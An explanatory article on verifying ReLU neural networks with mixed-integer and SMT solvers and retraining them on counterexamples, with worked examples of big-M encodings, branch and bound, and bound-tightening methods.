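# Verifying neural networks with mixed-integer and SMT solvers, and retraining them on the counterexamples

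## ReLU networks, specifications and counterexamples

Verifying a neural network means trying to prove mathematically that the trained network obeys a stated rule on every input in a given set. Engineers want such proofs for networks that help to control aircraft, robots or power systems, where a single wrong output can do harm and tests cover only a small fraction of the possible situations. For ReLU networks, a common family, the network and the rule can be written exactly as a set of constraints. A general-purpose solver then searches for an input that breaks the rule, and either finds one or proves that none exists. If it finds one, engineers can add that input to the training data, retrain the network and repeat the check.

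### What a ReLU network computes

A neural network takes a list of numbers, such as the brightness of each pixel in a picture, and passes it through successive layers of neurons. Each neuron multiplies the numbers from the previous layer by weights, adds the products and a constant called the bias, and applies a fixed "activation function" to the sum. The rectified linear unit, or ReLU, is the activation function max(0, z), which leaves positive sums unchanged and turns negative sums into zero. In *Reluplex*, Katz, Barrett and colleagues (2017) write a layer as V_i = ReLU(W_i V_(i−1) + B_i), where V_(i−1) holds the previous layer's values, W_i the weights and B_i the biases. The output layer usually leaves out the ReLU so that outputs can be negative. Training adjusts the weights and biases, which stay fixed during verification.

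A ReLU is "on" for a given input when its sum is positive and "off" otherwise. The input's activation pattern lists which ReLUs are on and which are off. When the pattern is fixed, each ReLU that is on outputs its sum and each one that is off outputs zero. The network then only multiplies by constants and adds, so it computes a linear function plus a constant. The inputs that share a pattern form a linear piece. Each piece is a polyhedron because linear inequalities define its boundaries. The network's output is continuous. Its slope changes only where two pieces meet, as Gaines and Bi (2026) note in *Characterizing the Discrete Geometry of ReLU Networks*.

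The same holds with several layers. Stargalla, Hertrich and Reichman (2025), in *The Computational Complexity of Counting Linear Regions in ReLU Neural Networks*, work through a network with two inputs, p and q, and two hidden layers of three neurons each. Six neurons allow 2^6 = 64 patterns, of which seven occur. In one of them, the first two neurons of each layer are on. The first layer is in that state when p > 0 and q > 0, and it then outputs p, q and 0. The second layer adds the condition q − p > 0, so the piece is the wedge q > p > 0, where the network outputs −p.

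A single piece is easy to deal with, but the number of pieces can grow exponentially with the number of inputs. A network with 300 ReLUs has 2^300 conceivable patterns, roughly a 2 followed by 90 zeros. Even counting the pieces that do occur is intractable in general. Stargalla and colleagues proved that an exact count is #P-hard for networks with a single hidden layer, which means that no fast algorithm exists unless a widely believed conjecture is false. A solver has to rule out large groups of pieces together, because it would never finish a network with 300 ReLUs if it went through them one at a time.

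### A network with three neurons

A network with one input and three ReLUs is small enough to solve by hand. Its input x lies between −1 and 2, and it computes

- h1 = ReLU(x)
- h2 = ReLU(−x)
- h3 = ReLU(x − 1)
- y = h1 + 1.5·h2 − h3

The rule is that the output y must never exceed 0.8.

| Range of x | ReLUs that are on | Formula for y | Values of y | Where y > 0.8 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| −1 to 0 | h2 | −1.5x | falls from 1.5 to 0 | x below −0.533 |
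| 0 to 1 | h1 | x | rises from 0 to 1 | x above 0.8 |
| 1 to 2 | h1 and h3 | x − (x − 1) = 1 | 1 throughout | everywhere |

The network breaks the rule when −1 ≤ x < −8/15 (about −0.53) and when 0.8 < x ≤ 2. In the left range, the output rises as x decreases, reaching 1.5 at x = −1, the edge of the allowed inputs. In the right range, the output levels off at 1, so every x from 1 to 2 breaks the rule by the same amount.

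Only the three patterns in the table, of the eight conceivable ones, hold over an interval of inputs, since h1 and h2 can never be on together. A fourth pattern, with all three ReLUs off, occurs only at x = 0. Authors disagree on whether such a point counts as its own region, and Stargalla and colleagues found six conflicting definitions of "linear region" in the literature. The choice doesn't affect verification, because the neighbouring formulas give the same output at that point.

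### Specifications and violations

A rule of this kind is called a specification. *A Robust Optimisation Perspective on Counterexample-Guided Repair of Neural Networks* (Boetius, Leue and Sutter, 2023) builds specifications from pairs of an input set and an output set. The network satisfies a pair if every input in the input set gives an output in the output set. A counterexample is an input in the input set whose output falls outside the output set. In the three-neuron network, the input set is the interval from −1 to 2 and the output set is every number up to 0.8. The input x = 0.9 is a counterexample because its output is above 0.8, while x = 3 cannot be one because it is outside the input set.

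Boetius and colleagues measure the severity of a counterexample with a "satisfaction function", which is any function of the output that is zero or more exactly when the output is acceptable. For the rule y ≤ 0.8, the natural choice is 0.8 − y. The violation is the amount by which this function falls below zero, which is 0.1 at x = 0.9 and 0.7 at x = −1, the worst point. Verification then becomes the problem of minimizing the satisfaction function over the whole input set. The specification holds if the minimum is not negative. Here it is −0.7, so the specification fails. Because 10·(0.8 − y) would serve equally well as a satisfaction function, violations of different rules cannot be compared without considering the scale of each function.

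The most familiar specification is image robustness. Suppose a classifier for handwritten digits correctly labels a picture of an eight. The input set contains every picture in which each pixel differs from the original by at most some small amount, usually written ε or δ, and the output set contains every list of ten scores in which "eight" comes first. A counterexample, called an adversarial example in the literature, is a picture that looks almost the same to a person but gets another label. The violation can be the highest wrong score minus the score for "eight". *The 7th International Verification of Neural Networks Competition (VNN-COMP 2026)* (Ladner, Kaulen and colleagues, 2026), a report on the field's annual contest of verification tools, explains that the contest's files leave the rule implicit and instead describe the counterexample as an input whose pixels lie within the allowed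 range and for which the classifier prefers zero, one or any other wrong digit. If no input meets that description, the classifier is robust around the original picture.

The other standard example is ACAS Xu, a collision avoidance system for unmanned aircraft that advises holding course ("clear of conflict") or turning weakly or strongly to the left or right. Its developers first stored the advice in a lookup table of more than 2 gigabytes, then explored replacing the table with 45 small networks that together need less than 3 megabytes. Each network has 300 ReLUs and five inputs: the distance to the other aircraft, two angles and two speeds. It computes a score for each of the five advisories, and the one with the lowest score is its advice. Katz and colleagues wrote ten specifications for a prototype of these networks. The third says that "clear of conflict" must not have the lowest score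 when an intruder is 1,500 to 1,800 feet away, almost straight ahead and approaching, and both aircraft are flying at 960 feet per second or more. They proved that all 42 networks to which this specification applied satisfy it.

The second of the ten rules says that "clear of conflict" must never be the worst-rated choice when the intruder is distant and much slower. The solver found counterexamples in 35 of 36 networks, but this behaviour was later judged acceptable because the networks have a strong bias toward repeating their previous advice. A counterexample shows that a network violates a rule, but someone still has to decide which of the two to change.

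### Tests, falsifiers and verifiers

The usual way to check a network is to run it on many inputs. Suppose a tester tries the three-neuron network at every quarter step from −0.5 to 0.75. All six tests pass, with outputs no higher than 0.75, even though more than half of the allowed inputs break the rule. The tests only show that the network passes at those six inputs. To extend the results to other inputs, the tester needs another fact, such as a limit on how steeply the output can change. The slope of this network never exceeds 1.5, so the pass at x = 0.75 guarantees a pass only for inputs within about 0.03 of it.

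The gaps between test points widen quickly as the number of inputs grows. Earlier certification work on the collision avoidance system included 1.5 million simulated encounters, but Katz and colleagues point out that this cannot rule out faulty behaviour in a network whose inputs vary continuously. Spread evenly over five inputs, 1.5 million points give about 17 settings per input. Each encounter passes through many points, but even 100 points per encounter would give only about 43 settings per input. Random sampling can show that bad inputs are probably rare, which is enough for some purposes, but it leaves open whether any exist.

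A falsifier does better than blind sampling because it searches for inputs that violate the specification. The best-known kind, the gradient attack, starts from an allowed input, computes the direction in which the violation grows fastest, takes a small step that way without leaving the input set, and repeats. It is fast, and any counterexample it finds is genuine, but failing to find one does not prove that none exists. For example, suppose the limit on the three-neuron network's output is raised from 0.8 to 1.2. Every x below −0.8 then violates the limit, but a search that starts anywhere to the right of zero climbs to y = 1, where the output is flat, and stops without finding a violation. Restarting from several random points helps, and here one start in three would land on the correct side of zero.

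The same thing happens on real networks, though how often depends on the network. *On the Effectiveness of Interval Bound Propagation for Training Verifiably Robust Models* (2018) reports results for a digit classifier whose training made it easy to verify. With changes of up to 0.1 per pixel, a gradient attack with 200 steps and ten restarts raised the error rate to 2.11% of the test images, while a mixed-integer solver could certify all but 2.23%. The attack therefore missed at most about a dozen images in ten thousand, and perhaps fewer, since the solver may have run out of time on some of them. *Evaluating Robustness of Neural Networks with Mixed Integer Programming* (2017) finds that the success rate of gradient attacks drops sharply when the nearest counterexample lies close to the edge of the allowed set. This suggests that a network trained so that its counterexamples lie near that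 edge could look robust under attack without being robust.

Boetius and colleagues use the word "verifier" only for a tool that is guaranteed to find a counterexample whenever one exists, so its failure to find one proves that none exists. The guarantee assumes unlimited time. Under a time limit there is a third possible answer, so the software that Li, Zhong and colleagues (2026) describe in *Bridging Control with Neural Network Verifier alpha-beta-CROWN* returns "verified", "falsified" or "unknown". A "falsified" answer is easier to check than a "verified" one, because anyone can run the network once on the counterexample, whereas a proof that none exists may rest on a search through thousands of cases. For this reason, when two tools in the competition disagree, Ladner and colleagues put the burden of proof on the one that reports a violation and run the network on the input it submitted.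 A wrong answer loses 150 points, while a right one earns 10.

### The loop of training and checking

Counterexample-guided training alternates between training and verification. Engineers train a network on ordinary data and pass it to the verifier with the specification. If the verifier returns a counterexample, they add that input to the training data with an acceptable output, or impose it as a training constraint, and retrain. The loop stops when the verifier proves that no counterexample remains. In a talk on their paper, Boetius and colleagues summarize the loop as finding and removing counterexamples while the network is unsafe. The method is still current, and the 2026 tutorial by Li and colleagues includes it among the ways to train controllers together with certificates of their stability.

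The idea goes back at least to *An Abstraction-Refinement Approach to Verification of Artificial Neural Networks* (Pulina and Tacchella, 2010). The paper's network had three hidden neurons and predicted the position of a robot arm's hand, along one axis, from the angles of its six joints. All 141 training examples lay within 0.35 metres of the centre, and the typical prediction error was a satisfactory 2.4 centimetres, but the solver found joint angles for which the network predicted a position more than 0.55 metres from the centre. The tightest limit the solver could prove on this distance was 0.575 metres.

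These neurons used a smooth S-shaped function instead of the ReLU, and the solver could not treat that function exactly. Pulina and Tacchella therefore gave the solver a coarser copy of the network, in which boxes enclosed the curve. A ReLU network needs no such copy, because a mixed-integer program can represent it exactly. Some of the resulting counterexamples were "spurious", meaning that they broke the rule in the coarser copy but not in the original network. The researchers treated these as weak spots and trained on them anyway. After they added one such input, labelled with the correct position from a simulator, the provable limit fell to 0.40 metres. Ten comparison networks, each trained with one random extra input, reached limits between 0.47 and 0.60. A second round lowered the limit to 0.355, against 0.40 to 0.56 for the comparison networks. A fully automatic version, which used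 the network's own output as the label, reached a limit of 0.45.

This evidence is thin by later standards, since it comes from one tiny network, one task and a single retrained network in each round. Pulina and Tacchella had no theoretical explanation for the effect. But they were right to compare the solver's inputs with random ones, and the solver's inputs did better in both rounds. *NeVer 2.0* (Guidotti, Pulina and Tacchella, 2020) describes the original program as the first to combine learning, verification and repair in a single tool. In the stricter form of the loop, every past counterexample becomes a constraint on the new weights. Boetius and colleagues trace this form to work from 2020.

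In the 2010 experiments, adding a single example and retraining sometimes left the solver unable to prove a limit it had proved before. A proof holds only for one fixed set of weights, and retraining changes them, so the verifier has to start again after every round.

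## Writing a ReLU network as a mixed-integer program

A mixed-integer program (MIP) is an optimization problem in which some variables must be integers. If the objective and constraints are linear, it is a mixed-integer linear program (MILP). Companies use MILPs to decide things like which warehouses to build, with a variable for each warehouse that is 1 if it is built and 0 if not. A ReLU network fits the same format because each ReLU is either on or off and is linear in both states. A general-purpose solver can therefore check the network again after every round of retraining.

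### Encoding one ReLU

A neuron with sum a has output h = ReLU(a). The limits on the network's inputs keep a between a lower bound l and an upper bound u. If l ≥ 0, the neuron is always on and h = a. If u ≤ 0, it is always off and h = 0. The encoding needs a binary variable only when l is negative and u is positive.

The constraints h ≥ 0 and h ≥ a prevent h from being too small, but it could still be too large. The correct upper limit depends on the neuron's state: h ≤ a when it is on and h ≤ 0 when it is off. Both limits cannot apply at once, since at a = 2 they would require h to be at least 2 and at most 0. The encoding therefore adds a variable z, which is 1 for on and 0 for off, and uses it to loosen the limit that doesn't apply:

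- h ≥ 0
- h ≥ a
- h ≤ u·z
- h ≤ a − l·(1 − z)
- z is 0 or 1

If z = 1, the limit h ≤ a − l·(1 − z) becomes h ≤ a. With h ≥ a, this gives h = a, and h ≥ 0 then rules out negative sums. The limit h ≤ u·z becomes h ≤ u, which has no effect because a never exceeds u. If z = 0, h ≤ u·z becomes h ≤ 0, so h = 0, and h ≥ a rules out positive sums. The other limit becomes h ≤ a − l, which holds because a ≥ l. At a = 0, z can take either value, and h = 0 in both cases. So for every sum, the constraints allow only the ReLU's output. Tjeng, Xiao and Tedrake give this encoding and proof in *Evaluating Robustness of Neural Networks with Mixed Integer Programming*.

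The name "big-M encoding" comes from an older form in which one large constant M replaces both u and −l. Fischetti and Jo (2017), in *Deep Neural Networks as 0-1 Mixed Integer Linear Programs*, state the same condition differently. They split the sum into a = h − s, with h and s both zero or more, and use a pair of "indicator constraints" to require one of the two to be zero. One such constraint is "if z = 1, then h ≤ 0" (their z is 1 when the neuron is off). Solvers accept these constraints directly but typically convert them to big-M inequalities internally, so the bounds still matter.

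A whole network needs one such group of constraints per neuron, plus linear equations that compute each sum from the previous layer. Choosing a value for every z fixes the activation pattern, which leaves an ordinary linear program over one linear piece. Choosing the input instead fixes everything else, as Fischetti and Jo point out, except the z of any neuron whose sum is exactly zero. So every allowed input yields a valid solution, whereas in many mixed-integer programs even finding one is hard. A solver can therefore start from an input that a gradient attack found and improve on it.

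The weights must be constants. If they were variables, the program would contain products of weights and neuron outputs and would no longer be linear. Fischetti and Jo conclude that the model does not suit training. In counterexample-guided training, the solver therefore only searches for inputs, and gradient descent or another method changes the weights.

### Other functions

The same method works for other piecewise-linear functions. In the table, l and u are again the lower and upper bounds on a, and each z is 0 or 1.

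| Function | Constraints |
|---|---|
| Leaky ReLU: h = max(a, c·a), with 0 ≤ c < 1 | h ≥ a; h ≥ c·a; h ≤ c·a + (1 − c)·u·z; h ≤ a − (1 − c)·l·(1 − z) |
| Absolute value: s = abs(a) | s ≥ a; s ≥ −a; s ≤ a − 2l·(1 − z); s ≤ −a + 2u·z |
| Maximum: m = max(a1, …, ak) | for each i: m ≥ ai and m ≤ ai + (Ui − li)·(1 − zi); z1 + … + zk = 1 |
| Clamp of a to the range p to q | q − ReLU(q − p − ReLU(a − p)) |

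A leaky ReLU multiplies a negative sum by a small fraction c. With c = 0, its constraints reduce to those of the ordinary ReLU. Max-pooling layers, common in image networks, output the largest of several values. Their encoding uses one binary variable per value to mark which is largest, and Ui is the highest upper bound among the other values. The encoding can omit any value whose upper bound is no higher than another value's lower bound. A clamp limits a number to a range. For example, clamping 12 to the range 0 to 10 gives 10 − ReLU(10 − 12) = 10. *Lyapunov-stable neural-network control* (Dai, Landry and colleagues, 2021) gives the encodings for the leaky ReLU, absolute value and clamp, and uses the clamp to keep a robot controller's commands within physical limits.

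Absolute values sometimes need no binary variables. Suppose the input set contains every picture whose absolute pixel changes from the original sum to at most δ. The program includes a variable for each pixel, constrained to be at least the pixel's change and at least the negative of that change, and limits the sum of these variables to δ. These variables may exceed the absolute changes, but the absolute changes still sum to at most δ.

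Softmax, the exponential function that turns a classifier's final scores into probabilities, is not piecewise linear, but most rules can be written without it. In *Maximum Resilience of Artificial Neural Networks*, Cheng, Nührenberg and Ruess (2017) show that one class's probability is at least α times another's exactly when its score before softmax is higher by at least ln α. A rule that only compares classes can therefore use the scores directly.

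### Strict inequalities and the choice of objective

A counterexample in the three-neuron network has y > 0.8, but solvers accept only ≥ and ≤. Writing y ≥ 0.8 would admit x = 0.8, where the output is exactly 0.8 and the rule holds. People usually add a margin, such as y ≥ 0.801. If the solver then finds no solution, it has proved only that y stays below 0.801, so it may have missed violations smaller than 0.001. The margin cannot be arbitrarily small, because solvers work with rounded numbers. *Mixed Integer Formulations*, in its guide to encoding decision trees, warns that Gurobi's solver treats a strict and a non-strict inequality as the same if the margin is below the solver's tolerance, which is one millionth by default.

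A fixed margin doesn't work for every rule. Dai and colleagues trained a function that must be zero at a robot's goal and positive everywhere else. Near the goal the function is close to zero, so any constant margin would fail there. They instead required the function to exceed a small multiple of a distance from the goal, and proved that any suitable piecewise-linear function meets this stricter condition after rescaling.

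The program also needs an objective, a quantity to maximize or minimize. If the aim is to find any violation, the objective can be a constant. In *An approach to reachability analysis for feed-forward ReLU neural networks*, Lomuscio and Maganti (2017) add the unwanted outputs as constraints, set the objective to zero, and prove that the network can produce such an output exactly when the program has a solution. The solver stops at the first solution, called the first-found counterexample.

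The alternative is to leave the limit on y out of the constraints, maximize the violation, and compare the maximum with the limit afterwards. This avoids the strict inequality. If the rule fails, the solution is the counterexample that violates it most. Dai and colleagues use this method, and treat a maximum of around one millionth as zero because of the solver's tolerance. Proving that a counterexample is the worst takes extra work, which is wasted if any counterexample would do.

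### Solving the three-neuron example by hand

For the three-neuron network, x lies between −1 and 2, so the sum x lies between −1 and 2, the sum −x between −2 and 1, and the sum x − 1 between −2 and 1. The program is to maximize y = h1 + 1.5·h2 − h3 subject to:

- h1 ≥ 0, h1 ≥ x, h1 ≤ 2·z1, h1 ≤ x + (1 − z1)
- h2 ≥ 0, h2 ≥ −x, h2 ≤ z2, h2 ≤ −x + 2·(1 − z2)
- h3 ≥ 0, h3 ≥ x − 1, h3 ≤ z3, h3 ≤ x − 1 + 2·(1 − z3)
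- −1 ≤ x ≤ 2, and z1, z2 and z3 are each 0 or 1

Solvers handle such a program with branch and bound, which splits it into cases and drops those that cannot contain a better solution. The method first solves the LP relaxation, in which every z may take any value from 0 to 1. This is a linear program, so it is easy to solve. The relaxation allows every solution the original program allows, so its maximum is at least the true maximum.

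For a single ReLU, eliminating z from the relaxed constraints leaves h ≥ 0, h ≥ a and h ≤ u·(a − l)/(u − l). On a graph of h against a, these three lines enclose a triangle with corners at (l, 0), (0, 0) and (u, u). In the example, the upper edges are h1 ≤ 2(x + 1)/3 and h2 ≤ (2 − x)/3. Since h3 lowers y, the relaxation sets it as low as possible, at the larger of 0 and x − 1. Adding the parts gives

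y ≤ 5/3 + x/6 for x up to 1, and y ≤ 8/3 − 5x/6 for larger x.

The bound rises until x = 1 and falls afterwards, so its maximum is 11/6, about 1.83, at x = 1. At that point the relaxation sets h1 = 4/3 and h2 = 1/3, with z1 = 2/3 and z2 = 1/3. No input to the network produces these values, because the two neurons are never on together. But x = 1 is an allowed input, and running the network on it gives y = 1, which violates the rule y ≤ 0.8. The solver can stop here if one counterexample is enough.

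To find the maximum, the solver picks a variable with a fractional value, here z1, and creates one problem with z1 = 0 and another with z1 = 1. It then solves the relaxation of each.

| Problem | Maximum of the relaxation | Reached at | z1, z2, z3 | Result |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| no z fixed | 11/6 | x = 1 | 2/3, 1/3, 0 | split on z1 |
| z1 = 0 | 1.5 | x = −1 | 0, 1, 0 | valid solution with y = 1.5 |
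| z1 = 1 | 1.5 | x = 1 | 1, 1/3, 0 | dropped |

With z1 = 0, the constraints give h1 = 0 and x ≤ 0. The bound becomes y ≤ 1 − x/2, which is highest at x = −1. At that point every z is a whole number, so the solution describes the real network. Its value, y = 1.5, replaces y = 1 as the incumbent, the best solution found so far. Since 1.5 is the maximum of the relaxation with z1 = 0, no other solution with z1 = 0 can exceed it.

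With z1 = 1, the constraints give h1 = x and x ≥ 0. The upper bound on y is 1 + x/2 up to x = 1 and falls beyond that, so it peaks at 1.5. Because z2 is still fractional, the network's output may not reach this bound for any input. Splitting on z2 would show that the output in this branch never exceeds 1. The solver can skip that split because the bound of 1.5 is no better than the incumbent. It drops the branch and reports the incumbent, y = 1.5 at x = −1.

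The dropped branch contains all the counterexamples with x between 0.8 and 2. They don't matter for finding the largest output, but they might for retraining, and recovering them requires different solver settings.

The stopping rule compares the incumbent's value, which is the best output found so far, with the "best bound", which is the highest value that any unfinished branch could still reach. The bound cannot be lower than the incumbent's value while the search continues. Gurobi's *Mixed Integer Programming Basics* calls the difference between them the gap and explains that a gap of zero proves that the incumbent is optimal. In the example, the incumbent's value rises from 1 to 1.5 and the bound falls from 1.83 to 1.5.

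A verifier can stop earlier if either number is enough to decide whether the rule holds. If the rule were y ≤ 2, the first relaxation would prove it without branching, because its bound of 1.83 is below 2. For y ≤ 1.6, that bound is inconclusive, but both branches have a maximum of 1.5, which proves the rule. For y ≤ 1.2, the input x = 1 satisfies the rule, and the solver finds the violation in the branch with z1 = 0. A gradient attack that starts to the right of zero gets stuck in this case.

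Cutting planes, or cuts, can lower the bound without splitting. A cut is an extra constraint that holds for every solution of the mixed-integer program but not for the relaxation's current solution. In the example, one cut is h1 + h2 ≤ 1 + h3. The left side equals the absolute value of x, which exceeds 1 only when x is above 1, and then h3 equals the excess. The relaxation's solution at x = 1 violates the cut because 4/3 + 1/3 is more than 1. Adding the cut gives y = (h1 + h2 − h3) + 0.5·h2 ≤ 1 + 0.5 = 1.5, since h2 is at most 1. The relaxation's solution is then x = −1 with every z a whole number, so no branching is necessary. A solver might not find this cut, but it has general methods for generating others. It adds cuts selectively because there are too many possible ones and each makes the linear program slower to solve.

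The values of l and u matter just as much. With l = −1,000 and u = 1,000 for every neuron, the program would still describe the network exactly, but its relaxation would allow h1 = 499.5 and h2 = 500.5 at x = −1. The first bound would then be 1,250.25 instead of 1.83, too loose to help the solver decide which branches to drop.

### The same search on digit classifiers

Gurobi's worked example *Adversarial Machine Learning* applies the same steps to a digit classifier with two hidden layers of 50 ReLUs. The input set contains every picture whose pixels, each between 0 and 1, differ from those of a particular image of a 4 by at most 5 in total. The objective is to maximize the score of the runner-up digit minus the score for "four". Two settings turn this into a yes-or-no question by stopping the solver early. It stops when it finds a picture with a positive objective, which is a counterexample,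 or when its upper bound on the objective falls below zero, which proves that the runner-up cannot outscore "four" on any picture in the set. Ruling out the other eight digits would take further runs or a larger program.

Simplifying the problem before the search left 78 binary variables for the 100 ReLUs. The first relaxation gave a bound of 2,456, and cuts lowered it to 491 before any branching. A heuristic (a quick search for valid solutions) then found a picture with an objective of −8.98, which the network still labelled correctly. After about 85 branch-and-bound subproblems, another heuristic found a picture with an objective of 9.40, which the network labelled as a nine. The solver stopped after 1.9 seconds with a best bound of 488. This picture is a real counterexample, but the largest violation could be anywhere between 9.4 and 488.

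Solving to optimality takes longer. In the tutorial for MIPVerify, the software that Tjeng and colleagues released, the solver looks for the smallest change per pixel that makes a small classifier label a seven as a nine. Since this is a minimization, the bound rises to meet the incumbent. In one run, the incumbent started at 0.497 and reached 0.0461 after 38 seconds, when the bound was 0.0325. The solver spent another 14 seconds proving that no smaller change would work. By then it had examined 3,276 problems, compared with 2^60 conceivable settings of the 60 binary variables. It reported success once the gap was below 0.01% of the incumbent, its default tolerance.

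The yes-or-no version of the question can be much faster to answer. With the limit set at 0.03 per pixel, well below the true minimum, MIPVerify proved in under a second that no such picture exists. Combining questions can also save time. Finding the smallest change that turned the seven into an eight took 532 seconds, and finding the smallest that turned it into a nine took 45 seconds, but a single program that accepted either digit took 24 seconds. These timings come from single runs on one picture with a solver version from 2020, so they show how the search behaves but are a poor guide to current speeds. Gurobi's example used version 13.0.2, and Gurobi (2026) released version 14.0 in November 2026.

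### How the approach developed

Several groups developed these encodings in 2017. Cheng and colleagues used a single M per neuron and computed how much disturbance a classifier could tolerate and still give its answer with confidence. Because a large M weakens the relaxation, they chose each M from the range of values its neuron could take. They also suggested adding the inputs the solver found to the training data, but did not test this.

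Lomuscio and Maganti used the same M throughout and applied Gurobi to a network that balances a pole on a cart. The solver proved, for instance, that when the pole leaned 4 to 5 degrees to the right near the centre of the track, the network always strongly favoured pushing right. Their method could handle more than 500 ReLUs. To allow for rounding, they let each neuron's equation be off by a tiny amount and limited the total error to about one millionth.

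Fischetti and Jo (2018) computed images that fooled a digit classifier by changing only two or three pixels. They could also add linear constraints that required the wrong digit to score at least 20% higher than any other, or that limited the change to any single pixel.

Tjeng and colleagues (2019) scaled the method up to an image classifier with 107,496 ReLUs. The solver ran out of time on only 0.31% of the test pictures. This was possible because the allowed changes to each picture were small, so most ReLUs were either always on or always off across the whole input set and needed no binary variable. Separate values for l and u were also essential. On a smaller network, going back to a single M raised the average time per picture from 3.5 seconds to 77 minutes, nearly all of it spent computing the bounds.

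### Software that builds the encoding

Few people now need to write these constraints themselves. MIPVerify, a tool built for verification, takes a network and an image and either finds the closest adversarial example or proves that none exists within a given range. It works with many solvers, and its documentation recommends Gurobi or the free solver HiGHS.

Other packages insert a trained network into any optimization model, so the user has to add the specification. Gurobi Machine Learning, first released in November 2022, reads networks from common training libraries and passes each ReLU to the solver as a "max" constraint, which the solver converts to mixed-integer form. *Using Trained Machine Learning Predictors in Gurobi* (2023), a talk by one of its developers, acknowledged that the resulting programs were often too hard to solve. The developers therefore also changed the solver, which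 now tries to recognize a network's layers among the constraints so that it can tighten the bounds one layer at a time.

Dowson, Parker and Bent (2025), in *MathOptAI.jl*, present a similar package and compare it with its main alternatives. All five handle ordinary layers with ReLUs, but they differ in what else they accept:

| Package | Language | Solvers | Leaky ReLU | Convolution | Max-pooling |
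|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| MathOptAI.jl | Julia | many | yes | yes | yes |
| OMLT | Python | many | no | yes | yes |
| Gurobi Machine Learning | Python | Gurobi | no | no | no |
| PySCIPOpt-ML | Python | SCIP | no | no | no |
| GAMSPy | Python | many | yes | yes | yes |

Anyone who uses such a package for verification has to check which formulation it builds. MathOptAI.jl passes a ReLU to the solver as a nonlinear function unless the user selects a mixed-integer formulation. It also offers a "gray-box" mode, in which the solver only evaluates the network and its derivatives at individual points. This mode can handle networks with hundreds of millions of parameters, but it works only with local solvers, so it can find counterexamples but can't prove that none exist.

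## Bounds on each neuron and tighter formulations

Loose bounds l and u leave the big-M encoding correct but weaken its LP relaxation, so the solver usually has to examine more cases. Whoever builds the encoding has to decide how much time to spend tightening the bounds before the search starts.

### How loose bounds slow the search

Suppose a user replaces the true bounds of all three neurons in the example by −100 and 100. The upper edge of each triangle in the relaxation, h ≤ u·(a − l)/(u − l), becomes h ≤ (a + 100)/2. The relaxation can then set h1 = 50 + x/2 and h2 = 50 − x/2, while h3 stays at the larger of 0 and x − 1. For x up to 1, this gives

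y ≤ (50 + x/2) + 1.5·(50 − x/2) = 125 − x/4.

For larger x the bound falls faster, so the maximum is 125.25, at x = −1, compared with 1.83 for the true bounds.

Splitting on z1 makes h1 exact but leaves h2 with its loose bound, so the two branches have maxima of 75.75 and 75.25. The solver must then split both on z2, solving seven linear programs where three were enough before. Proving the rule y ≤ 2 also takes all seven, where it took one before.

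A modern solver would improve bounds as bad as these by passing the limits on the inputs forward through the equations, but Fischetti and Jo found that the resulting bounds can still be rather inaccurate.

### Neurons that stay on or off

Good bounds can also remove binary variables, since a neuron needs one only if its bounds straddle zero. If the input set of the three-neuron network shrinks to the interval from 0.5 to 0.9, the first neuron is always on and the other two are always off. The network is then y = x, and a single linear program finds its maximum, 0.9.

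The literature calls such neurons stable and the others unstable. The number of unstable neurons predicts solving time much better than network size. Tjeng and colleagues compared two digit classifiers with the same layout and 4,804 ReLUs each, allowing changes of up to 0.1 per pixel. One averaged 121 unstable neurons per picture and took 3.5 seconds to verify. The other averaged 546 and took 136 seconds. A third network with ten times as many ReLUs, of which 312 were unstable, took 46 seconds. The two equal-sized networks differed only in their training, which can be designed to increase the number of stable neurons.

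Bounds on the output layer help in a similar way. If the bounds prove that a digit can never have the highest score, the program can leave it out. In the fastest of these networks, this removed 6.6 of the ten digits on average.

### Four ways to compute bounds

Interval arithmetic is the method that requires the least computation. It uses the ranges of the neurons in one layer to compute the range of each sum in the next. For the upper bound, it multiplies each weight by whichever end of the previous neuron's range gives the larger product, then adds the products and the bias. The lower bound uses the smaller products. If the inputs vary independently, the ranges are exact for the first layer. In later layers they are too wide, because the calculation doesn't account for neurons sharing inputs. In the example, h1 lies between 0 and 2, and h2 and h3 lie between 0 and 1, so interval arithmetic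 puts y between −1 and 3.5. But y could reach 3.5 only if h1 and h2 were both at their maximum, which no input can achieve.

Linear bound propagation keeps track of some of this dependence by bounding each neuron with a linear function of the input instead of a number. For an upper bound on y, it replaces h1 and h2 by the upper edges of their triangles. It replaces h3, which lowers y, by a line α·(x − 1) that never lies above the ReLU, where the slope α can be anything from 0 to 1. The result is

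y ≤ 5/3 + x/6 − α·(x − 1).

The highest value is 2 with α = 0 and 3.5 with α = 1. With α = 1/6 the x terms cancel, so the bound is 11/6, about 1.83, for every x. CROWN picks a slope of 0 or 1 for each neuron, while its successor α-CROWN adjusts all the slopes by gradient descent. Sosnin and Tsay (2024) point out in *Scaling Mixed-Integer Programming for Certification of Neural Network Controllers Using Bounds Tightening* that α-CROWN, run to convergence, gives the same bounds as linear programming with the big-M relaxation.

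The linear programming method solves two linear programs per neuron, one to minimize its sum and one to maximize it, subject to the relaxed constraints of all earlier layers. The slowest method keeps the binary variables and solves two mixed-integer programs per neuron. This gives exact bounds, but each program can be nearly as hard as the verification problem itself. A time limit reduces the solving time, and the solver's best bound is valid even if it stops early.

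| Method | Upper bound on y |
|---|---|
| Interval arithmetic | 3.5 |
| Linear bound propagation, α = 0 | 2 |
| Linear bound propagation, best α | 1.83 |
| Linear programming | 1.83 |
| Mixed-integer programming | 1.5 |

Suppose the network had another layer containing a neuron with the sum y − 1.9. Interval arithmetic would give this sum an upper bound of 1.6, and propagation with α = 0 would give 0.1, so the neuron would need a binary variable with either bound. The linear program would give −0.07, which proves that the neuron is always off.

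One compromise between these methods is to solve the programs over a few layers at a time, using the ranges already found for the layer where each piece begins. *Efficient Global Robustness Certification of Neural Networks via Interleaving Twin-Network Encoding* (Wang, Huang and Zhu, 2022) illustrates the loss of tightness with a network of two inputs and two hidden neurons, whose exact maximum output is 0.125. Solving each layer exactly but separately gives an upper bound of 0.15, and relaxing the whole network at once gives 0.144. *Bound Tightening using Rolling-Horizon Decomposition for Neural Network Verification* (2024) applies mixed-integer programs to overlapping parts of a network in parallel. On problems from the annual verification competition, its bounds were significantly tighter than those from propagation, and it settled some previously open problems.

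Another compromise is to use the slower methods only where they can help. Tjeng and colleagues began with interval arithmetic and solved a linear program only for neurons whose state was still undecided. Using linear programs from the start gave an equally good encoding but raised the average time per picture from 3.5 to 7.8 seconds. Interval arithmetic also supplies the l and u inside the linear programs. *Pruning for efficient deterministic global optimization over trained ReLU neural networks* (2026) notes that better starting bounds therefore make the later tightening more effective.

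### When tightening repays its cost

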